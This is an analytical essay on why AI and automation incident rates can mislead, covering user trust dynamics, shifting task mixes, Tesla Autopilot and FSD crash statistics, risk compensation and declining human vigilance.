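Denrell and March analysed the general problem of how people and organisations learn from experience in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). Learners repeat what went well and avoid what went badly, so they stop collecting information about the options they avoid. A learner whose good first result was luck will find out by trying again, but one who gives up after an unlucky bad result won't. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. The effect biases learners against options with variable results and against new options that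 get better with practice, and AI tools are often both.

The plant experiments are a likely example. Trust in the automatic controllers did not recover fully when their reliability improved, and Lee and See suggest that this may be because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer watch the automation work. They also cite evidence that people who first used a system when it was unreliable continued to trust and use it less after it improved. The problem is smaller for tools that people can observe without relying on them, such as a display that highlights possible targets. An AI answer at the top of search results is similar, because people who don't trust it still see it.

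Quitting also changes the mix of users. Everyone still using the 90% tool after three tries has noticed no failures, so it looks better to them than it is. They may also be less observant than the people who left. Suppose half of the original users notice every failure and the other half notice only one in five. About 27% of the observant users quit, but only 6% of the others, so the unobservant users' share rises from 50% to 56%. The tool's incident rate would probably rise slightly as a result, even though neither the tool nor any individual's habits had changed.

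### False alarms

Operators notice a warning system's false alarms much more easily than its misses, when it fails to warn of a real danger. A false alarm interrupts the operator, who looks for the danger and finds nothing. The operator may never find out about a miss, because the system gives no signal when it happens. *Type of automation failure*, a thesis from Georgia Tech, found that false alarms reduced operators' trust significantly more than misses did.

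False alarms can lead people to rely less on an alarm, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, described by Lee and See, people responded more slowly to warnings when some were false. The delay affects real warnings too, because operators cannot tell in advance which are real.

A more sensitive alarm can make people less safe. In an invented example, an alarm detects 99% of fires but gives so many false warnings that staff act on only 60% of its warnings, so they respond to about 59% of fires. With a less sensitive alarm that detects 90% of fires and whose warnings staff act on 95% of the time, they respond to about 86%. In a 1985 analysis cited by Dzindolet and colleagues, Sorkin and Woods similarly concluded that the setting that worked best for the aid alone did not work best for the aid and operator together. In incident figures, the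 missed fires in the first building would be attributed to staff ignoring the alarm, even though they learned to ignore it because its setting produced so many false warnings.

### Why overtrust is slow to correct itself

If a user notices only a share v of a tool's failures, the updating rule counts the rest as successes. Perceived reliability then settles around 1 − fv, where f is the failure rate, instead of the true value of 1 − f. A tool that fails 10% of the time will seem 98% reliable to someone who notices one failure in five. That person cannot distinguish it from a tool that fails 2% of the time but whose failures are always obvious.

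Experience corrects this belief very slowly, if at all. The user notices a failure about once in 50 uses, and with α at 0.1, the effect of each noticed failure has almost entirely worn off before the next. People also watch a tool less when they trust it, as Lee found in the fourth plant experiment, and this lowers v further.

Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people do not learn the right answers. In their third experiment, 203 students each had five conversations with a language model about questions they had already answered. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence. Students were also randomly assigned either to be told the correct answer after each conversation or to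 receive no feedback.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students clearly learned which model to believe when they got feedback. Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference, and the 10-point gap in favour of the worse model could easily be chance. When students had been unsure about the last question, as in the second experiment, a model that had given four wrong answers persuaded 89% of them, and a model that had given four right answers persuaded 90%.

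Students in that second experiment rated the always-wrong model as incorrect more often than the always-right one, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale, but they followed its advice just as much. A survey of their opinions would have suggested some caution that they did not show in their behaviour. Because the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, the results are a poor estimate of how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. But an always-wrong model should also be unusually easy to recognise, and most real tools give their users much weaker evidence of a problem.

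How quickly people can correct overtrust depends on what they use the tool for, so the same failure rate could make programmers wary but leave dieters confident. A programmer may find out within seconds that code doesn't run. Someone who takes advice about a diet or a career may wait years for a result, which could still have many other explanations.

### Changes in perception when the tool stays the same

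Other people's opinions can change reliance directly. In the experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slower responses. News coverage can raise or lower reliance among millions of people at once. It also reaches people who have given up on a tool and so have few other ways to hear that it has improved. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can give too much weight to memorable experiences, so one vivid story may influence them more than months of uneventful use.

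Fluent prose also makes a tool seem more reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users may mistake a polished style for accuracy, because language models tend to present invented facts as confidently as true ones. Jones and colleagues compared full conversations with a message that only stated that a wrong answer was correct. The conversations persuaded 42% of participants to give up a correct answer, compared with 17% for the message. The claims were equally false, so the extra persuasion came from how the model presented them.

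Stated confidence had much the same effect on people before language models existed. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994), when an automated system expressed high confidence in a diagnosis, people were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong, and looked at less information before deciding. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants. Some saw a language model's answers, and one group also saw its stated confidence. In that group, people's overconfidence, measured as their confidence minus their accuracy, roughly doubled to around 15 percentage points.

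Developers may unintentionally make this worse. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research that traces models' confident tone partly to training on human preferences, because people prefer answers that sound certain. An update could therefore make a model seem more reliable without changing its failure rate.

Success on easy tasks can mislead people too. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 easy questions, each with a 99% chance of a correct answer, has an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes. That record is decent evidence about easy questions but almost no evidence about hard ones. Ibrahim and colleagues write of an "illusion of universal competence" that hides a general-purpose model's weak spots. Operators in the plant studies did better, since a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce their trust in the others. But each controller had its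 own job, while a chatbot takes every kind of request through the same text box. Some users still trust a chatbot for some questions and not others. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions in an unfamiliar field.

### Do people rely too much or too little?

Researchers have found plenty of evidence both that people reject better algorithms (Dietvorst and colleagues) and that they prefer algorithmic advice (Logg and colleagues). Experience explains some of the difference, because the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues describe appears after people have seen the algorithm err, but it can't explain everything. The Georgia Tech thesis found that people often underestimated an aid's reliability, while *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) notes that people may keep depending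 on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it.

It is also unclear whether people forgive humans more readily than machines. In a plant simulation that Lee and See describe, trust fell quickly after poor performance whether participants thought they were working with a person or an automatic controller. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues is ambiguous. Among participants whose advisor was right only half the time, the language model's success rate fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, and the human advisor's fell from 50% to 45%. The model's rate fell further, as algorithm aversion would predict, but was still higher at the end. With between 53 and 77 people in each group, the difference between the two declines is only suggestive.

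The same group of people can accept a tool's wrong answers when their trust is high and reject its correct ones when their trust is low. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave 20 doctors 30 cases to diagnose with a simulated AI assistant that was right 71% of the time. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. When they had initially disagreed with the assistant, they switched to its wrong diagnoses 26% of the time if their trust was high, and 8% if it was lower. At low trust they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers did not assign trust at random, and they pooled all the cases, so some of the contrast may be between trusting and sceptical doctors. Only the acceptance of wrong answers is likely to reach an AI incident database. A doctor who accepts a wrong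 diagnosis may harm a patient because the AI failed, but if a doctor rejects a correct one and the patient suffers, the harm will be recorded as ordinary human error.

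## How much people use a tool and for which tasks

When people use a tool more because they trust it more, some of the new tasks are harder than the ones they gave it before. These harder tasks can raise the overall failure rate even when the tool has improved at every kind of task.

In an invented example, an AI assistant fails on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Its users know roughly which tasks it tends to fail, so only 5% of the tasks they give it are hard. A new version halves both failure rates, and users respond by giving it more hard tasks, which now make up 40% of the total.

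| | Failure rate, easy tasks | Failure rate, hard tasks | Share of tasks that are hard | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2% | 20% | 5% | 2.9% |
| New version | 1% | 10% | 40% | 4.6% |

The overall rate is an average of the rates for easy and hard tasks, weighted by how often each kind comes up. The old version's overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%, and the new version's is 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.6%. If users had kept the same mix of tasks, the overall rate would have dropped to 1.45%. With the new version, it exceeds the original 2.9% once more than about 21% of tasks are hard. Statisticians call this kind of reversal, where the overall rate rises although the rate for each kind of task falls, Simpson's paradox.

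A tool's failure rate can rise even as total failures by people and the tool fall, depending on what happened to the hard tasks before. In every 10,000 tasks, the new version receives 3,500 more hard ones than the old version did, and it fails on 350 of them. If people used to do those 3,500 tasks themselves and got 25% wrong, they made 875 mistakes, so giving the tasks to the tool prevented 525 failures while raising the tool's failure rate. If people used to leave those tasks undone, all 350 failures are new.

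Failure rates also don't measure how much harm each failure does. Someone who used to ask a chatbot for recipes and now asks it about drug doses may get wrong answers as rarely as before, but those answers are far more dangerous.

### Autopilot and the freeway

Driver assistance is the best-documented case of a changing mix of tasks. The driver can switch the system on and off many times in one trip, and the car can record how far it went in each mode. Tesla's Autopilot, which is Level 2 on the car industry's automation scale, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Level 1 covers features that control only one aspect of driving, such as automatic emergency braking.

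In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes. Between the third quarter of 2018 and the first quarter of 2021, cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) asked how much of that gap came from the roads where people used Autopilot.

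Tesla didn't give the miles or crashes behind its averages or separate them by road type, so Goodall used data from two other studies. Researchers at MIT followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, for 323,384 miles, mostly around Boston. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more made up 93% of the Autopilot miles but 30% of the manual miles. A national study recorded about 3,500 drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Those drivers had 386 fairly serious crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads.

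The adjustment asks what each group's crash rate would have been if both had driven the national mix of roads, 28% freeway and 72% other. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. Let x be its unknown freeway rate, and assume that its rate on other roads is 2.01 times as high, as in the national study. Then

0.93x + 0.07 × 2.01x = 23.9

which gives 22.3 crashes on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Reweighting these to the national mix gives 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or about 38.6. The same steps barely change the manual rate, which goes from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual drivers already used a fairly typical mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%.

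The adjustment reduced Autopilot's average advantage across all eleven quarters from 43% to 10%. In two of those quarters, Autopilot had the higher crash rate after the adjustment.

Goodall also adjusted Tesla's crash rates to match the ages of the driving public, which raised them by about 11%. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, 47.5% were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of licensed US drivers, and very few were under 25, the age group that crashes most. The adjustment applies to Tesla drivers whether or not they are using Autopilot, so it affects comparisons with other cars but barely changes the 10% gap between Autopilot and manual driving.

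The 10% is a rough figure, because it depends heavily on how much safer freeways are. If other roads had 2.3 times as many crashes per mile instead of 2.01, Autopilot's advantage would disappear. Airbag crashes, which are closer to what Tesla counted, were no rarer on freeways in the national study. Using them would leave the advantage at about 47%, but the data included only nine or ten such crashes. In Tesla's own later figures for manual driving, airbag crashes are about 3.5 times as frequent off the highway, and using that ratio would make Autopilot look about a third worse than manual driving. That would probably overcorrect, since some of the 55 mph roads that Goodall counted as freeways are more dangerous than the limited-access roads that Tesla calls highways. It seems fairly safe to say that correcting for road type reduces Autopilot's advantage, but the size of the reduction is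 uncertain.

Researchers can no longer extend this series reliably. In January 2023, Tesla merged its two manual categories, with and without active safety features, and revised its past figures. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) found that the merged group's crash rate was close to the old rate for cars without active safety features. This is strange because most drivers leave those features on, and Goodall could not establish the reason. For the first quarter of 2021, the comparison rate rose from 48.8 to 101.6 crashes per 100 million miles, and Autopilot's apparent advantage rose from 51% to 79%, even though the figures covered the same driving.

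### Full Self-Driving by road type

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also works on city streets. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system and needs an attentive driver. Tesla now publishes much better data on it in *Article 39*, a collection of evidence meant to win approval in Europe. The data include miles and crashes for four types of road. The table covers North America from January to October 2025. "Major" collisions are those in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. The manual group consists of Teslas with active safety features.

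| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | FSD lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local access (residential streets) | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |
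| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% |

FSD's crash-rate advantage over manual driving is 61% across all roads, which is larger than its advantage on three of the four road types. This is because FSD drivers do a larger share of their miles on highways than manual drivers do, and both groups crash less there. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual group and kept its own crash rate on each type, its advantage would have been 48%. This correction is much smaller than Goodall's, mainly because drivers use FSD off the highway far more than they used Autopilot there.

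The same correction makes FSD's improvement over time look larger. In the first quarter of 2024, 73% of its miles were on highways. By October 2025 that had fallen to 62%, which Tesla attributes to a major software release, version 13, at the end of 2024. Drivers apparently took the better software into town. Comparing the first ten months of each year gives three different accounts of the same system:

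- Major collisions rose from 106 to 382, because miles rose about 4.5-fold.
- Major collisions per mile fell by 20%.
- With the 2024 mix of roads held fixed, they fell by 26%.

The shift to harder roads hid about a quarter of the improvement. The same effect was much stronger in the invented example, where the change in mix reversed the trend. The improvement came from non-highway driving. The highway rate rose by 17%, but with only 29 highway collisions in 2024, this could easily be chance.

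In Europe, FSD had 3 collisions in 65.5 million km on highways and 9 in 36.6 million km on other roads, according to figures published by EVwire, a news site on electric vehicles. Tesla's headline figure is that FSD goes 4.1 times as far between collisions as manually driven Teslas. Adjusting FSD's driving to match the manual drivers' mix of roads lowers that to about 3.1. Neither ratio is precise, because there were only 12 collisions in total. One more highway collision would cut the highway ratio from about 5 to about 4.

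### Record crash counts

Most people hear about crash counts rather than rates. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) reported a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. The count comes from reports that carmakers must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA doesn't require them to report miles driven, which two US senators complained about in a letter to the agency (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The official data therefore can't show whether the record came from a higher crash rate or from more driving.

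*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that the danger has grown. Airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance reached 950 in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42%.

Mileage accounts for much of the increase. FSD drivers covered 4.25 billion miles in 2025 and another billion in the first 50 days of 2026, according to Teslarati (2026), a site for Tesla enthusiasts. At that pace the 2026 total would be about 7.3 billion, but the site expected growth to bring it to about 10 billion. Depending on which total is used, crashes per mile would have risen by between 15% and 60%. The move to city streets would explain a rise of only about 7%, if FSD crashes remain 2.9 times as frequent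 per mile off the highway as on it, as they were in 2025.

Something else probably contributed. The software may have got worse, drivers may have been less attentive, or they may have used FSD on harder stretches of the same types of road. The crash and mileage figures also don't cover exactly the same driving, because the crash reports include Autopilot and the mileage does not. The result depends heavily on a February mileage figure that has to be guessed from an enthusiast site, which is a good reason for NHTSA to collect miles and road types, as the senators requested.

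### Who drives the worst miles

Splitting the data by road type doesn't fully separate easy driving from hard driving. The same highway is more dangerous in fog, at night or in heavy traffic, which is when a cautious driver takes over. In an investigation of Tesla's safety claims, Reuters (2026) cites research showing that drivers often avoid assistance systems in complicated traffic, where the technology feels unsafe to them. Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare for an exit, maneuvers that are riskier than staying in a lane.

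Suppose Tesla owners drive 100 million miles on one type of road. Of these, 80 million are easy, with 0.2 crashes per million miles, and 20 million are hard, with 1 crash per million. The software is exactly as safe as the drivers on both easy and hard miles. Owners use it for 10 million miles, of which 9.5 million are easy and 0.5 million are hard.

The software then has 2.4 crashes in 10 million miles, or 0.24 per million. Manual driving has 33.6 crashes in 90 million miles, or 0.37 per million, because people still drove 19.5 million of the 20 million hard miles manually. The software looks 36% safer, although it has no effect on safety.

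Tesla's comparisons don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and Tesla acknowledges that these could affect when drivers choose to use FSD. It therefore describes its results as associations, not as estimates of what FSD causes. Selection could plausibly explain a good part of the 40% to 69% gaps across road types, but it would have to be quite strong to explain them fully, because most are larger than the gap in the example.

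Selection can also make both groups look worse at once. Suppose there are 60 million easy miles with 0.2 crashes per million, 20 million medium ones with 0.5 and 20 million hard ones with 1, whether the software or a person drives. At first drivers use the software only for the easy miles, so its crash rate is 0.2 and the manual rate is 0.75. Then they come to trust it with the medium miles too. Its rate rises to 0.275, because those miles are harder than its old ones, and the manual rate rises to 1, because only the hard miles are left. The total number of crashes stays at 42.

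So far, this should hardly affect the manual group in Tesla's data. FSD accounted for only about 7% of the miles in the 2025 comparison, and the manual drivers' mix of roads barely changed from the year before. It would matter much more for a tool that most people use most of the time.

### The last few seconds

A driver may brake or grab the wheel just before impact, so anyone compiling crash statistics needs a rule for whether to count the crash under FSD or manual driving. Tesla counts a crash under FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes in which the system was active within 30 seconds of impact.

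A driver might take over when a car on FSD drifts into the wrong lane, struggle to recover, and hit another car eight seconds later. Tesla would add this crash to the manual group, while NHTSA would receive it as a driver-assistance crash. Because the manual group is so large, moving 38 major collisions from it to FSD would raise FSD's 2025 rate by 10% but lower the manual rate by only 0.3%.

A longer window also has a drawback, because it counts crashes that drivers caused themselves well after switching the system off. Tesla could show how much this matters by publishing its rates under both rules.

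### The wrong comparison group

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineering professor who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, criticised both the five-second rule and what he called "easy miles" in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025). He gives the example of sun glare, in which FSD reportedly turns itself off. Glare also makes it hard for people to see, so the driver has to take over at a dangerous moment.

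His strongest objection is to the comparison group. Tesla's headline claim that FSD has seven times fewer major collisions compared it with the average US vehicle, which is more than 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features. Learning whether switching FSD on makes a Tesla safer requires a comparison with similar Teslas that have FSD off. On highways, Teslas travel 8.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD on and 5 million with it off, a ratio of about 1.8.

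Reuters also found that Tesla had counted only crashes in which airbags deployed for its own cars, but had used crashes in which a vehicle was towed away for the national average. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla had claimed that its cars went ten times as far between crashes. When a University of Michigan researcher compared airbag crashes on both sides, the figure fell to about three times, without adjusting for the cars' age, the drivers or the roads.

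The national figures aren't an independent check on road type either. The government's crash data don't divide roads as Tesla does, so Tesla split the national average using the ratio of highway to other crashes among its own manual drivers. Tesla argues that the comparison within its own fleet is the most valid one and already shows a clear benefit. That comparison is better, but it shows a much smaller benefit than the headline figure and still doesn't resolve the problem of who drives the worst miles.

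Koopman also complained that Tesla's definition of a highway was unclear, which matters because some state highways are several times deadlier than interstates. Tesla's European evidence is more specific, limiting the category to high-speed roads with controlled access. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than driving without it. That seems right for the 2025 report he was discussing. The figures by road type have since made a benefit more likely, but they don't establish how large it is.

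The senators warn that misleading safety statistics may also encourage drivers to rely on FSD too much (Office of Senator Markey).

### Risk compensation

People can also take more risks without changing the task. A driver with better brakes may take the same road to work but drive faster. Psychologists and economists call this risk compensation.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the mid-1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded dashboards and other protection. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without these features. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the rules, projected it forward and found that about as many people died as the model predicted. He concluded that drivers had cancelled out nearly all of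 the benefit. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents increased, as one would expect if protected drivers had become more reckless.

This was a bold conclusion to draw from national totals, which depend on many things besides how people drive. Critics pointed out that the totals mixed cars built to the new standards with older cars and other vehicles. The result also depends on what the death rate would have been without the rules, which nobody observed.

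In the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a fleet of Munich taxis for three years. Some had anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard, but the taxis were otherwise the same. The fleet had 747 accidents, and the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, although the difference could have been chance.

The researchers also had observers ride as ordinary passengers without knowing which brakes the taxi had. The observers rated the drivers with anti-lock brakes as taking sharper turns, keeping to their lane less accurately and causing more conflicts with other traffic. In a later year the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with bad records. Accidents fell sharply, so the drivers had evidently been able to drive more safely before.

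Taxi drivers may be unusual, since they earn more by driving faster and quickly learn what their brakes can do. Evidence from ordinary drivers usually shows a smaller offset. In a 2009 evaluation for NHTSA, Kahane and Dang estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Cohen and Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly.

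James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) helps explain why results differ so much. People are more likely to compensate when they notice the safety measure, when it affects them directly, when they can gain from taking more risk, and when nobody is controlling their behaviour. Anti-lock brakes in a taxi meet all four conditions, but a stronger steering column doesn't meet the first because the driver never feels it.

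Driver assistance passes most of them as well. The driver can see it working and gains free time or a quicker trip. Reuters reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders in November 2025 that the company was almost comfortable letting people text while using FSD. Six months later, Tesla had not allowed it. Five former Tesla workers also told Reuters that video from cars using FSD regularly showed speeding, and one said the cars regularly exceeded speed limits by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced an aggressive mode called "Mad Max". A driver who selects that mode gives up some of the system's safety for speed. The resulting crashes would count against FSD even if the software had become better at avoiding them at any given speed.

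### Harder and newer work for AI assistants

Users of AI assistants seem to be taking on harder work too, though the evidence is thinner than for cars. In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic compared its own engineers' use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February and August of that year. Average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Building new features rose from 14% to 37% of the work, and designing or planning code from 1% to 10%.

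The task mix changed a lot in six months, and any count of the agent's mistakes over that period would reflect the change. The company released better models during that time, but its staff were also getting used to the agent, so the study can't show how much of the shift came from the better models. Claude itself rated the complexity of the tasks, and people who work for an AI company are probably quicker than most to try new uses for the agent.

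The engineers also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude was work that nobody would have done otherwise, such as small tools and repairs that had never been worth the time. Failures in this kind of work have no human record to compare them with. A bug in a dashboard that nobody would otherwise have built adds an incident, whereas a bug in a payment system might replace one that a person would have written. Conversely, some programmers told the research organisation METR during its trial of coding tools that they wouldn't do certain tasks without AI. The comparison then leaves out the tasks for which people rely on AI most.

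The mix of tasks doesn't always shift towards harder work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Most of this increase came from existing users changing their habits rather than from new users. Many personal questions are trivial, which would lower the rate of harmful failures per message. But others are about medication or a legal dispute, and the person asking may have no colleague to check the answer.

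## How closely people check a tool's work

If people stop fewer of a tool's failures, the tool can do more harm even when it fails no more often and its tasks are no harder. Checking takes time, and as failures become rarer, each check is less likely to find one.

Suppose a user needs two minutes to check an answer, the check finds 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs the user an hour of extra work. If a share f of the answers is wrong, a check saves 0.8 × f × 60 minutes on average. It is worth making only if

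0.8 × f × 60 > 2

which means that f must be above about 4.2%. Now suppose a new version lowers the failure rate from 5% to 4%. With the old version, a user who checked 1,000 answers spent 2,000 minutes on checking and lost another 600 to the 10 errors that got through. With the new one, a user who checks nothing loses 2,400 minutes to 40 errors. The user has saved 200 minutes, and four times as many errors do harm.

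This is a reasonable choice if the lost hour is the only harm. If mistakes also harm a customer or patient, the user has stopped checking too early from that person's point of view. Few people do this calculation or switch from checking everything to checking nothing, but people who cut back gradually have the same incentive. The incentive also grows as checking gets harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

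### Monitoring and rare targets in the laboratory

People can also stop paying attention without deciding to. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using a simple flight simulation with 40 people over four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

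After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those using automation whose reliability alternated. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. It disappeared in a second experiment, in which participants' only task was to monitor the system. They detected failures very well, and varying the automation's reliability made no difference.

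So complacency seems to require other work that competes for attention, which most jobs involving AI include. The result also means two tools with the same average failure rate could produce different numbers of incidents, because users might stay alert with a tool whose reliability varies but stop watching one that fails at a steady rate. But this comparison was between steady and changing reliability, so it provides little evidence about whether people miss more failures when failures are rarer.

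In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Much rarer targets can be even harder to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They also had less practice recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

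Some of these misses are easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer more quickly when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty responses. Letting them correct an answer greatly reduced these misses. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that in a harder search, through simulated X-rays of luggage, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

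### When less vigilance cancels an improvement

If each target represents a tool failure and each miss a failure that does harm, these results give a rough idea of how far a drop in vigilance can offset an improvement in the tool.

| | Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed | Missed targets per 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% | 7% | 3,500 |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 10% | 16% | 1,600 |
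| Wolfe and colleagues | 1% | 30% | 300 |
| Luggage game, more common items | 1% | 8% | 80 |
| Luggage game, rarest items | 0.15% | 73% | 110 |

In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, lower vigilance reduced the benefit of rarer targets but didn't eliminate it. Targets became 50 times rarer, falling from 50% to 1%, but the share missed rose from 7% to 30%, so missed targets became only about 12 times rarer. The elasticity of the uncaught share is ln(0.30/0.07) / ln(0.01/0.50), or about −0.37, well above the break-even value of −1 at which the improvement in incident rates would disappear. At this elasticity, halving a tool's failure rate would cut harm per use by about 35% instead of 50%.

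In the game, players' vigilance fell enough to cancel the gain. If an item went from appearing in 1% of bags to 0.15%, it would be almost seven times rarer, but players would miss about nine times as large a share of it, so more of these items would get through. The number of misses would fall below the original 80 only if the item appeared in fewer than about 0.11% of bags.

The game figures probably overstate the effect, because they use the edge of each frequency band. The 92% figure averages in items far more common than 1%, and players may have done worse on items that appeared exactly 1% of the time. Still, the contrast between the two datasets fits the earlier point that lapses matter most where people start out catching nearly everything.

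How much of the work a tool does also matters. A medical system might only point out abnormal symptoms, or it might also suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and finally give the drug. Across 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, a higher degree generally went with better results while the automation worked and worse results when it broke down and people had to take over. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlation with degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown.

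The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments that compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlations were 0.68 and −0.90, although not all six experiments measured breakdowns. Rank correlations also show how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much. Even so, these results are a reason to be cautious when a coding assistant that used to suggest changes begins to make them itself, especially since a breakdown is obvious but a programmer has to notice an agent's mistake before correcting it.

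### Drivers over several weeks

Laboratory sessions last minutes or hours, so they can't show how checking changes as people get used to a product. The best evidence on that comes from drivers. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent volunteers cars for a month and filmed them driving. Some of the cars had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Ten people drove a Volvo that also had Pilot Assist, which both keeps that distance and centres the car in its lane. Drivers counted as disengaged when they handled electronic devices or took their hands off the wheel.

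At first, drivers were about as likely to be disengaged with either system as when driving manually, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American research body that led the trial. After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to Reagan, quoted in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet.

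A shorter study, or one that looked only at the average for the month, would have missed most of this. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports no overall difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in how often these ten people did other things at the wheel. Their phone use with Pilot Assist increased only in the second part of the trial.

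*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* applied the same analysis to 29 more people, in groups of ten, ten and nine. According to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*, the first group had Volvo's standard system, the second had better lane centring and the third had updated attention reminders. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group's behaviour didn't change, but its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. With so few people in each group, it is unclear whether the software or the drivers caused the differences between groups.

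An invented example shows how such a change could affect a crash rate. Suppose attentive drivers catch 95% of a system's failures and distracted drivers catch 60%. If drivers are distracted 15% of the time, about 10% of failures get through. If they are distracted 30% of the time, about 15.5% do. The manufacturer would then have to reduce the system's failure rate by about a third to keep crashes per mile the same.

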